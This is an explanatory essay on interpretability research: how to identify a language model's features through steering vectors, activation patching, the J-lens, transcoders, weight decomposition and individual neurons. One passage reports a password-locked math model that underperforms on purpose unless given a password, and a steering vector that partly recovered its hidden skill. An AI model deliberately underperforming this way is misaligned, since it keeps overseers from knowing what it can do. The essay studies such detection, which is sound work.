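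Curvature can settle the matter. Suppose instead that the layers turn (x, y) into (x², y²). With the rotated coordinates a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2, the first output becomes

x² = a²/2 + ab + b²/2

The product ab rules out a description in which a and b act separately, so the axes must be the features. For a quadratic σ, a known algorithm can recover on the order of d^1.5 random directions in d dimensions, or about 262,000 for d = 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms.

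This is consistent with the limit on the exponent test, where a quadratic response cannot favour more directions than there are dimensions. That test reduces the later layer's response to one distance. In this example, if the response were only the sum x² + y², it would be the same for every direction of push and would not reveal the axes. Keeping the two outputs separate preserves the information needed to identify the axes.

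The algorithm with the d^1.5 guarantee is far too slow for a language model, because its running time grows as roughly the sixth power of d. Mack and Turner used a faster algorithm whose guarantee covers far fewer features than there are dimensions. They also tried an exponential σ, which uses derivatives of every order. This method is not guaranteed to find the true directions, but it worked best in their experiments. It could learn 512 vectors for a model with 7 billion parameters in about 30 seconds.

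One test used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the best vector raised its accuracy from 3 to 23 per cent. This is a practical success but limited evidence about true features, because all the guarantees assume that the real layers behave almost exactly like the formula, with each direction acting in one step and independently of the others. Ten layers of a transformer can also chain several steps, and Mack and Turner put that part of the response into an error term they hope is small.

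### The best push may not lie along the feature

A search that finds the most effective push exactly can still miss the direction along which the model represents a feature. Take two features with directions of length 1 that lie 60 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.5, 0.866)

Suppose later layers need the strength of the first feature and must not confuse it with the second. They can take the dot product of the activation with

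r = (1, −0.577)

which gives 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂. A push of length 1 along f₁ changes this reading by 1. A push of the same length along r changes it by the length of r, which is 1.155. The most effective push is therefore 15 per cent stronger than a push along the feature, and it points 30 degrees away from it. Like the probe direction discussed earlier, it is a blend that raises the first feature and lowers the second.

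So "the feature's direction" could mean either f₁, which earlier layers write, or r, which later layers read. MELBO and other searches by effect tend to find directions like r. Contrastive directions are closer to f₁, because they come from the difference between activations with and without the concept. The two methods can therefore give different directions without either being wrong.

The two directions can differ substantially even when features overlap much less than in this example, as they usually do in a language model. If a readout in 4,096 dimensions exactly cancels 1,024 other features with random directions, the best push is again about 30 degrees from the feature, because cancelling them rules out a quarter of the dimensions. For 2,048 features the angle is about 45 degrees. A real model probably leaves some interference uncancelled, which would make the angle smaller.

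The exponent test has the same ambiguity. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's formula, the response depends on the push's components along the directions that later layers read. A contrastive direction 30 degrees from the readout would have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with it. In their denoising network, a similarity of about 0.8 was enough to lower the exponent substantially. Contrastive directions could therefore have too low an exponent even if they perfectly match what the earlier layers write.

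### Eight hundred ways to write code

The 60-degree example has one most effective push, but a researcher who accepts any push that is effective enough may find a great many. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, started from a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply in Python. They added it at layer 8 and recorded the average activation it produced at layer 16. They then trained a new vector to produce the same activation at layer 16 while staying perpendicular to the first. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

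The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the procedure could give at most 2,048 perpendicular vectors. It gave 1,558 before the rest shrank towards zero. Most of the vectors up to the 800s still made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language. The first 700 or so also gave nearly the same predictions on the test prompt as the original vector. The effect carried over to other kinds of prompt.

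The new vectors had a length of about 20, while MELBO had fixed the original's at 7. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found that those they scaled down to 7 stopped producing code. They offered two explanations but didn't fully believe either.

The first explanation is that the model represents common concepts redundantly. Code has to combine with many other features, so the model might benefit from having several directions for code and using whichever interferes least at the time. If so, more common concepts should have more directions. They did find far fewer close matches for a vector that made the model reply as an alien species, and for one that made it write a science problem. But they noticed this pattern only afterwards, and doubted that redundancy would require anything like 800 directions.

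Their second explanation is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning they exploit the network's response to activations that never occur naturally. The vectors' lengths fit this explanation well. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner counted as evidence against it that the vectors work on many prompts and that some concepts have far more vectors than others. Neither finding is decisive; an artificial perturbation, for example, can still work on many prompts. A better test, which they suggested but did not run, is to let the model write code normally and check whether its activations contain any of these vectors.

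A commenter was not surprised by the result, because several layers of a network can easily map perpendicular inputs to similar outputs. The commenter confirmed that the activations at layer 16 were similar across the code vectors and much less similar across random ones. The training procedure aims for this similarity, so the check shows that the procedure worked but doesn't explain why so many solutions exist.

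Could all the vectors share a small component along one "write code" direction? Mutually perpendicular vectors can do this, but only to a limited extent, because the squares of their cosine similarities with any one direction cannot add up to more than 1. If 800 vectors share the component equally, each has a similarity of at most

1/√800 ≈ 0.035

to the shared direction. For vectors of length 20, the shared component is then at most 0.71. So if this component did all the work, a push of length 0.71 straight along the shared direction would be enough to make the model write code, a tenth of the length of the original MELBO vector. Another commenter suggested how to look for such a direction: choose a measure of how much the output resembles code and take its gradient.

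The experiment contains some evidence against the idea. If layers 9 to 16 acted linearly, averaging vectors that all produce the same result at layer 16 would also produce that result, because averaging preserves their shared component. But the average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary reply with no code, and the average of the first two produced code only some of the time. As one commenter noted, the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of only 4.5. Individual vectors fail at a length of 7. The average's short length would explain its failure if each vector has to cross its own threshold, but it wouldn't matter if all the vectors worked through one shared linear component. The averages therefore suggest that many of the vectors produce the same behaviour through partly separate mechanisms, although this rests on a few samples from one small model.

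The general problem is identifiability, or whether the observed effects determine the direction. If a change n has no influence on later layers, then v and v + n have the same effect, and no experiment on the output can distinguish them. When the layers act linearly, choosing the shortest vector makes the answer unique. But in the 60-degree example, the shortest push with a given effect lies along r, not f₁. Recovering f₁ also requires knowing what the model normally writes, which can't be learned from the effects of pushes.

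Mack suspects that large stretches of a transformer are "many-to-one" in this way, with many independent directions in an early layer feeding into fewer directions in a later one. If so, it would be hard to identify a true feature in the early layer by its effect, even without noise or adversarial directions. Comparing dictionaries trained on activations does not avoid the problem either, because SAEs trained with different seeds also differ in the features they learn, though for other reasons.

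### Effects through an unused route

Searches by effect can also find a direction that works for the wrong reason. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, A and B, and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If B's answer changes to A's, the copied activations seem to contain the relevant information. Subspace patching copies only the component along a direction v of length 1:

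b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

where a and b are the activations on the two prompts. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that the patch can have the desired effect even if the model never uses v to carry the information.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is 0 on both prompts, so the activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the model's answer would change if the second coordinate rose to 1. Patching either coordinate alone from A into B leaves the answer unchanged. Patching along the diagonal, v = (0.707, 0.707), turns B's activation into (0, 1) and changes the answer. The prompts differ along the diagonal because of the first coordinate, but the patch changes the answer through the second, which doesn't vary across real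 prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names as the person giving something away. The right answer is the other name. Earlier work had shown that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a search by effect, to find directions that would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They searched once among the neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after it.

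| What the patch copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The neuron direction | 47% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the output weights read | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 54.8% |
| The residual-stream direction | 141% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that relevant later components read | 128% | 63.1% |

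A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. Copying one neuron direction had more effect than copying all the neurons, which is suspicious because if the layer really carried the position of the names, copying all the neurons should have carried it too. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect, as in the two-dimensional example. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, so it is a much better candidate.

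Neurons are especially prone to this problem. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, but they write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space don't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream safer. They also show that patching along one direction is equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, which could explain why researchers could edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

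Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied to the original paper, which Geiger had also co-authored. They argued that its definition would count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice came from the way the directions were trained and evaluated. The 60-degree example partly supports the first objection. The feature's own direction, f₁, also has a component perpendicular to the direction that later layers read, and that component has no influence on the output. Having such a component therefore can't be enough to reject a direction. The neuron direction is suspect because its effect depended on such a component and the layer as a whole didn't have that effect.

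Pushing activations along a direction, instead of copying a value from a first prompt, can activate an unused route just as easily. In the two-dimensional example, a push along the second coordinate would have a large effect, so the direction would look like a feature. Researchers would also have to check whether real text ever moves activations along it.

### Two features for "green"

A direction can have a real role in the model and still have no effect on a particular answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two dictionary features that were active on the word "green" and on passages about it, and that raised the scores of tokens related to green. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, but suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other did not change it.

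The other feature concerned green as a numerical colour code, like those used in web pages. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Researchers who tested only the question about grass would have dismissed the feature as inactive or redundant. Reading only the descriptions would have led them to the opposite mistake of expecting both features to matter for grass.

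The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one tends to activate. The first was connected to features for naming colours in several languages, and the second to features for predicting the next digit of a colour code. To test whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the later features.

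That is a modest gain on ten groups, and the predictions are still far from reliable. But the example illustrates that a model's response to a direction depends on how later layers use that direction in a given prompt. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's test depends less on one question than the grass test does, but it could still make a feature look unimportant if later layers use that feature only in a special context.

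### A direction for every token

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, narrows the choice of directions by tying each one to a token the model can output. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the matrix of slopes between an intermediate layer and the last one, called the Jacobian. It gives the effect of a tiny change in an activation h at token t on the final activation at the same token or a later one, t′. They average it over 1,000 prompts and all such pairs of tokens:

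J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

In its last step, the model turns the final activation into scores using a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The J-lens direction for a token is its row of the product WJ. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's usual rescaling and then W, and list the tokens with the highest scores. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to mention a concept from its use of the concept in one prompt.

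In deep causal transcoding, slopes alone did not determine which pairs of early and late directions to choose. The J-lens avoids this problem by fixing the late directions in advance, one for each token. This gives a single answer, but only because the researchers have decided that the vocabulary is the right list of concepts. If a model splits a number such as twenty-two into two tokens, the J-lens has no separate direction for that number. Each J-lens direction is also an average gradient, so it is more like r than f₁ in the 60-degree example.

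The lists of tokens can still be informative. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The lists were mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just showed the next token.

Better evidence comes from changing the activations. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out France and then Paris. The researchers took the J-lens directions for two possible intermediate answers, swapped the activation's components along them, and left everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged. In tasks like this, the swap changed the final answer. When they suppressed the J-lens component more broadly, the model still wrote fluently but struggled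 with complex reasoning. They also report that most of the model's features lie outside this component, so even a perfect J-lens would not give a complete list of features.

Anthropic invited an outside researcher to assess the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) considers a simpler explanation, that France and Paris share a general "French" direction and the exchange changes the answer directly. If so, exchanging the final answers should work about as well as exchanging the countries. In the middle layers it worked considerably less well, which suggests that the model computes the country first. The reviewer was also impressed that, in arithmetic, successive intermediate results appeared in successive bands of layers. Directions computed from differences between average activations worked in the same bands, so the pattern doesn't depend on the J-lens.

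The reviewer replicated the core findings on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, although on some prompts swapping the answer worked as well as swapping the intermediate step. The reviewer is convinced that models have a kind of working memory, but regards the J-lens as only an approximate way to read it. Averaging slopes over ordinary text gives noisy directions, and the noise should do more harm when intervening on the model than when reading from it. For example, deleting a J-lens direction would remove only part of the concept and would also disturb other things.

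Other replications used much less data or much smaller models. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* describes a J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B based mainly on 25 sequences of 128 tokens, excluding the first four tokens of each sequence, which had abnormally large activations. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the method did worse than the older logit lens, which applies W directly to an intermediate activation, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are old and weak, and may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the J-lens was designed to show. Still, the result means we cannot assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in every transformer.

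### Testing the J-lens with the exponent

If J-lens directions are units that later layers read, the exponent test should favor them over their mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran this test on Qwen3.6-27B at the suggestion of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. They perturbed layer 36 of 64, which is in the band where the J-lens gives readable results but well away from the output.

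The test needs pairs of directions that are close to perpendicular. Only one pair of English tokens met the usual limit of 0.1 on cosine similarity, so the researchers had to relax the limit to 0.25 to get more. Suitable pairs were easier to find in Chinese. From 1,200 single-token Chinese words, the researchers chose 100 pairs with low similarity, using each word only once.

The exponent gave no evidence that the J-lens directions are privileged in the model, while contrastive directions in the same model had exponents above 2. Ferreira da Silva concluded that J-lens directions are probably not aligned with the model's features or favoured by its error correction. Because the exponent had separated candidate features from controls so well before, he and Heimersheim trusted the J-lens less after this result. They also trusted the exponent less, because there was good evidence for the J-lens.

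Both updates seem right, because the two kinds of evidence are compatible. Exchanging J-lens components shows that the directions overlap with something the model uses, but even a rough overlap may be enough to show this. The exponent is a stricter test because it falls towards 2 as a direction turns away from the one that later layers read. A noisy average could therefore lose most of the signal while still corresponding to the right concept.

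The two methods also measure different parts of the response. The J-lens uses slopes at the unperturbed activation, in the middle of the activation plateau, where later layers respond weakly. The exponent describes the response to pushes large enough to leave the plateau. If error correction suppresses small signals along every direction, it could be hard to tell from slopes on the plateau which directions have their own thresholds beyond it.

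The problem may instead be the starting text. A model can use a direction for "France" to work out the country's capital, but it may not use that direction in the middle of an unrelated web page. The second "green" feature behaved this way. Contrastive directions passed the test from generic text, so not every feature needs a relevant context, but concepts that serve as intermediate steps may depend on context more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could check this by measuring the exponent on prompts where swapping the same two J-lens components is known to change the answer.

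## Looking for features in weights, neurons and several layers at once

Contrastive directions, SAE latents and J-lens directions all describe the activations of a single layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that single-layer activations are probably the wrong place to look for features, and researchers have since tried combinations of layers, the model's weights, its neurons and the history of its training. Splitting up the weights has worked best on small networks where the correct answer is known. In language models, each of these methods still needs an assumption to select among competing descriptions, and the assumption differs from method to method.

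### Dictionaries that cover more than one layer

A transcoder is a network that researchers train to imitate an MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y as a sum of a few learned directions:

y ≈ Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ

Most of the strengths zᵢ are zero on any one token. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. A crosscoder rebuilds the activations of several layers from one list of latents.

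This extra information solves part of the problem. In the x² example, a transcoder has to predict only the layer's output, so the nine directions that the output weights ignore no longer matter. The transcoder may still need several latents to approximate x².

The curve and the coloured shapes are harder cases. One commenter on the Apollo post imagined an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data fall on a curve. The model doesn't use the curve, but a transcoder would still cut it into segments and learn to predict each rotated segment from the original one. A crosscoder trained on both layers would do the same. If both layers represent coloured shapes, using one latent for red squares is still sparser than using separate latents for red and square. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that the plain versions of both methods have similar problems to SAEs, but considered the methods a step in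 the right direction.

End-to-end SAEs still work at one layer, but researchers train them to preserve the model's predictions, so they can drop information that later layers ignore. This should help with the curve but not with the shapes, because a dictionary of compounds also preserves every prediction and is still sparser.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined how much of a real transcoder corresponds to something in the model by looking for latents that nearly copy a single neuron, reading and writing along almost the same directions. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these copies made up roughly half of the latent activity in late layers. They also checked which latents reappeared when training started from a different seed.

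| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur with another seed | Share of recurring latents that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

About 90 per cent of the neuron copies recurred at every transcoder size. Of the other latents, about 9 per cent recurred in the smallest transcoder and 1 per cent in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron copies reliably correspond to something in the MLP. This conclusion fits the small transcoders better than the largest, where about half of the recurring latents don't copy a neuron.

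They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to tiny changes in their input. The two agreed mainly on the neuron copies. A latent can therefore help predict the MLP's output on ordinary text and still be wrong about how that output responds to a small change in the input. This is a reason to be cautious about using transcoder latents as candidates in a perturbation experiment.

### Splitting the weights into parts

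Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which are the same whatever text the model reads. The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Component c measures the layer's input along the direction v_c and writes the result along u_c. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

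A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, just as 6 is both 2 + 4 and 1 + 5, so the training objective adds further requirements. One is that the model should need as few components as possible on each token. A second network estimates each component's importance as a number g between 0 (not needed) and 1 (essential).

Another is that any combination of unneeded components can be switched off, fully or partly, without changing the output. During training, VPD multiplies each component by a number between g and 1. An essential component has g = 1, so it stays fully on, while an unneeded one has g = 0 and can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The objective penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's.

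The model also needs to be tested with some of the unneeded components on, not only with all of them off. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a decomposition with a separate component for every passage in the training data, each built to produce the right output for that passage. With only the matching component on, the predictions are perfect, yet the components reveal nothing about how the model works. Switching on some of the other components disturbs the output, which exposes the problem.

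The same requirement can distinguish colours and shapes from compounds, as the following illustration shows. It is not in the paper. Suppose a weight matrix copies the strengths of red, blue, square and circle to four separate outputs. Four components, one for each feature, can do this, and each object needs two of them. Using compounds instead would require a component that responds to red squares and ignores the other three objects. But

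red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle

so any dot product that is zero for the three objects on the right is also zero for red squares. Compound components inevitably respond to each other's objects, and switching on the unneeded ones spoils the output.

Now suppose that the model really does use compounds, with four neurons that each compute

ReLU(colour + shape − 1)

for one combination. On a red square, the neuron for red circles receives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. It outputs nothing whether its component is on, off or in between. The compound components now pass the test, and since each object needs only one of them, the objective prefers them to separate colours and shapes. The two models can have identical activations before this matrix, so an SAE trained there would find the same latents in both. Parameter decomposition favours the right answer in each case.

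The objective also has to define a simple component, and this definition is less secure. In one theoretical network, 64 separate computations fall into eight groups, and the weights of each group add up to a single matrix of the form u vᵀ. An objective that only counts the components needed on each token gives no reason to split the groups. VPD therefore adds a penalty on components that are needed often. The penalty for one component needed on 2,000 tokens is about 10 per cent higher than the total for two components needed on 1,000 tokens each. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of simplicity and that this penalty may not be the best choice. Even with the penalty, some components appeared to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along v_c or against it.

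### From toy models to a language model

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in 2025. Each component was as large as the whole model, so the method needed a great deal of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later that year, introduced the smaller u vᵀ components and tested them by switching unneeded ones off at random.

Researchers applied these methods mainly to toy models, where the methods recovered known mechanisms, even ones that were in superposition or didn't line up with individual neurons or layers. In a transformer trained on an artificial task, parameter decomposition also found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. These results are the most direct evidence that any of these alternatives can find the right units. However, one of APD's test cases was the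 network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, which Bhagat, Heimersheim and others later showed was probably not computing in superposition.

Random switching rarely finds the most damaging combination of components, so VPD also searches for such combinations using gradient ascent and trains the decomposition to withstand them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available components, and an average of 205 were needed on each token.

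When VPD was rerun with between half and four times as many components available, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count. Transcoders used nearly every latent they were given. So VPD seems to remove one source of non-uniqueness, dependence on dictionary size.

VPD also found computations spread across attention heads, a kind that activation-based methods have struggled to separate. One pair of components made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while removing other components of the same matrix had little effect.

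The comparison with transcoders is less decisive. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD damaged the model's predictions less for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, although VPD's results depended less on the choice of objective. VPD's components were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents.

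None of this is a direct comparison with SAEs. A later experiment used VPD components to remove a model's German while preserving its other languages, and Heimersheim asked whether an SAE would have done just as well. He expects VPD to be better because it is more principled, but wanted to know by how much.

VPD's components also fall short of its own standard. With only the needed components on, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. A search for a damaging combination of unneeded components produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Components that supposedly don't matter can therefore severely damage the output when combined.

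Complete robustness might be the wrong goal, because a thorough search can combine small amounts of interference from many unused circuits until the model's output changes. Requiring robustness to such a search could mean rejecting a decomposition that is correct for practical purposes. But under a weaker requirement, whether a decomposition passes depends partly on how thorough the search is, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfactory rule for choosing that.

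It is also unclear how well VPD works in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied it to one matrix in Gemma-2-2B. The paper tested the components by giving a language model five passages, four that activated one component and one that activated another, and asking it to pick the odd one out. The model was right 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With components from the paper's own method, ASPD, it was right 62 per cent of the time. ASPD also worked on a matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

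ASPD pairs each weight component with a latent from a dictionary of activations. The latent determines when the component is on, and the components that are on must reproduce the matrix's output. ASPD uses activations because weights alone allow many decompositions, and activations can reveal which parts the model uses. But it omits the requirement that unneeded components can be switched off in any combination, because including it had mixed or negative effects. Without that requirement, ASPD can again favor compounds because they are sparser. It therefore brings back some of the ambiguity of activation dictionaries in exchange for scale and readability.

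### Training models with few connections

Another option is to change the model so that its units are easier to find. One commenter in the July 2026 exchange called this the best route to natural features. Penalizing connections to the residual stream should push the model to store common concepts in a few coordinates.

For example, suppose 20 neurons use the same concept. They need 1,280 non-zero weights to read it if it is spread over 64 coordinates, but only 20 if it has its own coordinate. For a concept that only one neuron uses, the saving is just 63 weights, so the pressure to give a concept its own coordinate is greatest for concepts that many neurons use. This pressure is much weaker in an ordinary transformer.

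In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all their weights at zero. The circuits for simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss, but training took far more computing power.

This removes some non-uniqueness by construction, but the resulting features belong to the new model. An ordinary model trained on the same text might organise its computation differently. Researchers can train a "bridge" that translates activations between the two models, but they must then check whether the translation preserves the ordinary model's own units.

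Heimersheim is enthusiastic about these models, partly because a fully understood one would be a proof of concept. With bridges, it could also provide known answers for testing other methods. For instance, researchers could check whether the exponent p is highest along the coordinates that a sparse model demonstrably uses. For ordinary models, he still thinks perturbing activations to list the active features could be a shortcut, although researchers can't yet use the exponent to confirm that such a list is correct or complete.

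### The case for neurons

A language model's features may be its individual MLP neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so neurons are a natural set of units, and finding them doesn't require training a dictionary. Most researchers gave up on them because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire helped establish that view, but argued against it in an October 2026 essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". The best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face.

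In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes figures from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of these sides have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

A 2023 OpenAI project interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL itself is about 70 per cent, from a random sample of 500 neurons. Part of the increase may come from a looser standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports Neel Nanda's objection that the essay defines a single meaning too broadly and that several of its examples still look mixed.

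In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce tested which neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They estimated each neuron's contribution to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and set the others to their average values.

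About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. SAE latents gave no smaller or more accurate account. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the nonlinear step, and circuits described in those coordinates were about 100 times larger.

This is good evidence that we can describe a behaviour compactly in terms of neurons. It is weaker evidence about whether each neuron is a unit, since two hundred neurons is a lot for the difference between singular and plural. Some of them probably handle different steps of the task, but the model may also spread a single feature over many neurons.

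Heimersheim accepts that neurons may have clearer meanings than researchers thought. But he doesn't expect neurons to be enough, mainly because language models seem to perform more separate computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. In the small network trained with the L4 loss, for example, the inputs share neurons, so describing each neuron separately would not reveal the 100 functions.

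He also worries that the passages that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of it. The essay argues that weaker activations matter less. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder latent's, but neurons were noticeably less coherent when the examples came from their whole range of activity.

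Weak activations also matter to the model, at least collectively. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, they reconstructed the layer's output worse than a constant guess would have. But with a single trained linear correction, the model's predictions were more accurate than with transcoders in place of the MLP, so the lost activity, though necessary, may be simple to replace.

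Neurons missed some specific concepts. For 76 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the passage that most activated the best transcoder latent contained the target phrase. This was almost never true of the best neuron. The transcoder may have found phrases that the model represents across several neurons, or it may have learned common phrases from the text, and this test doesn't show which.

Heimersheim is also unpersuaded by the essay's evidence against superposition. Many of the experiments retrain a layer with as few as ten neurons and find no superposition there. But random directions in ten dimensions typically overlap by 0.32, compared with 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Interference would be severe in the small layer, so a network could easily avoid superposition there and still use it at full size. He is reserving judgement on some of the claims until Cammarata's technical paper appears.

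Choosing neurons removes one kind of non-uniqueness, because they are the same whatever seed or dictionary size a researcher uses. But researchers still have to decide how to describe each neuron, and which neurons to group when a computation is spread over several.

### Following features through training

Some groupings that look arbitrary in a finished model may make sense given how the model developed during training. Cammarata suggests that neurons pick up related meanings as they develop, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

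Heimersheim doesn't accept that this replaces superposition, but he likes it as an explanation for some neurons. Early in training, a neuron might represent meadows. As the network learns finer distinctions, the same neuron could start helping to recognise dogs, tennis balls and flowers, because these often appear in photographs of meadows. Someone who saw only the finished network would have to guess what connects them. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that Cammarata proposes studying both the connections between neurons and how neurons develop during training.

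Daniel's worry about leftover structure applies to any single checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in training). A perturbation test could correctly detect that the model responds to leftover structure without showing what purpose, if any, that structure serves. Daniel thinks "training stories" about how structure develops would be especially useful for isolating the effects of a particular kind of later training, such as training a model to be a helpful assistant.

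Researchers could also test a candidate feature by repeating the exponent test at successive training checkpoints, to see whether the preference for its direction appears when the model acquires the corresponding ability.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose parameter decomposition as another way to follow training, but leave this to future work. Each training step changes the weights, and they suggest describing that change as strengthening, weakening or modifying existing components, or adding new ones. Since many of the components are interpretable, this might show what the model learned in that step.

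Tracing features through training still requires a way to recognise the same feature at two checkpoints. This is much like matching latents between seeds, and it is harder if a feature splits, merges with another or moves to different neurons between checkpoints. A record of how features developed could help researchers choose between two decompositions of the finished model, but to build that record they need decompositions of the earlier models. Heimersheim thinks it is unclear whether studying training or studying finished models will be easier, and wants researchers to pursue both.
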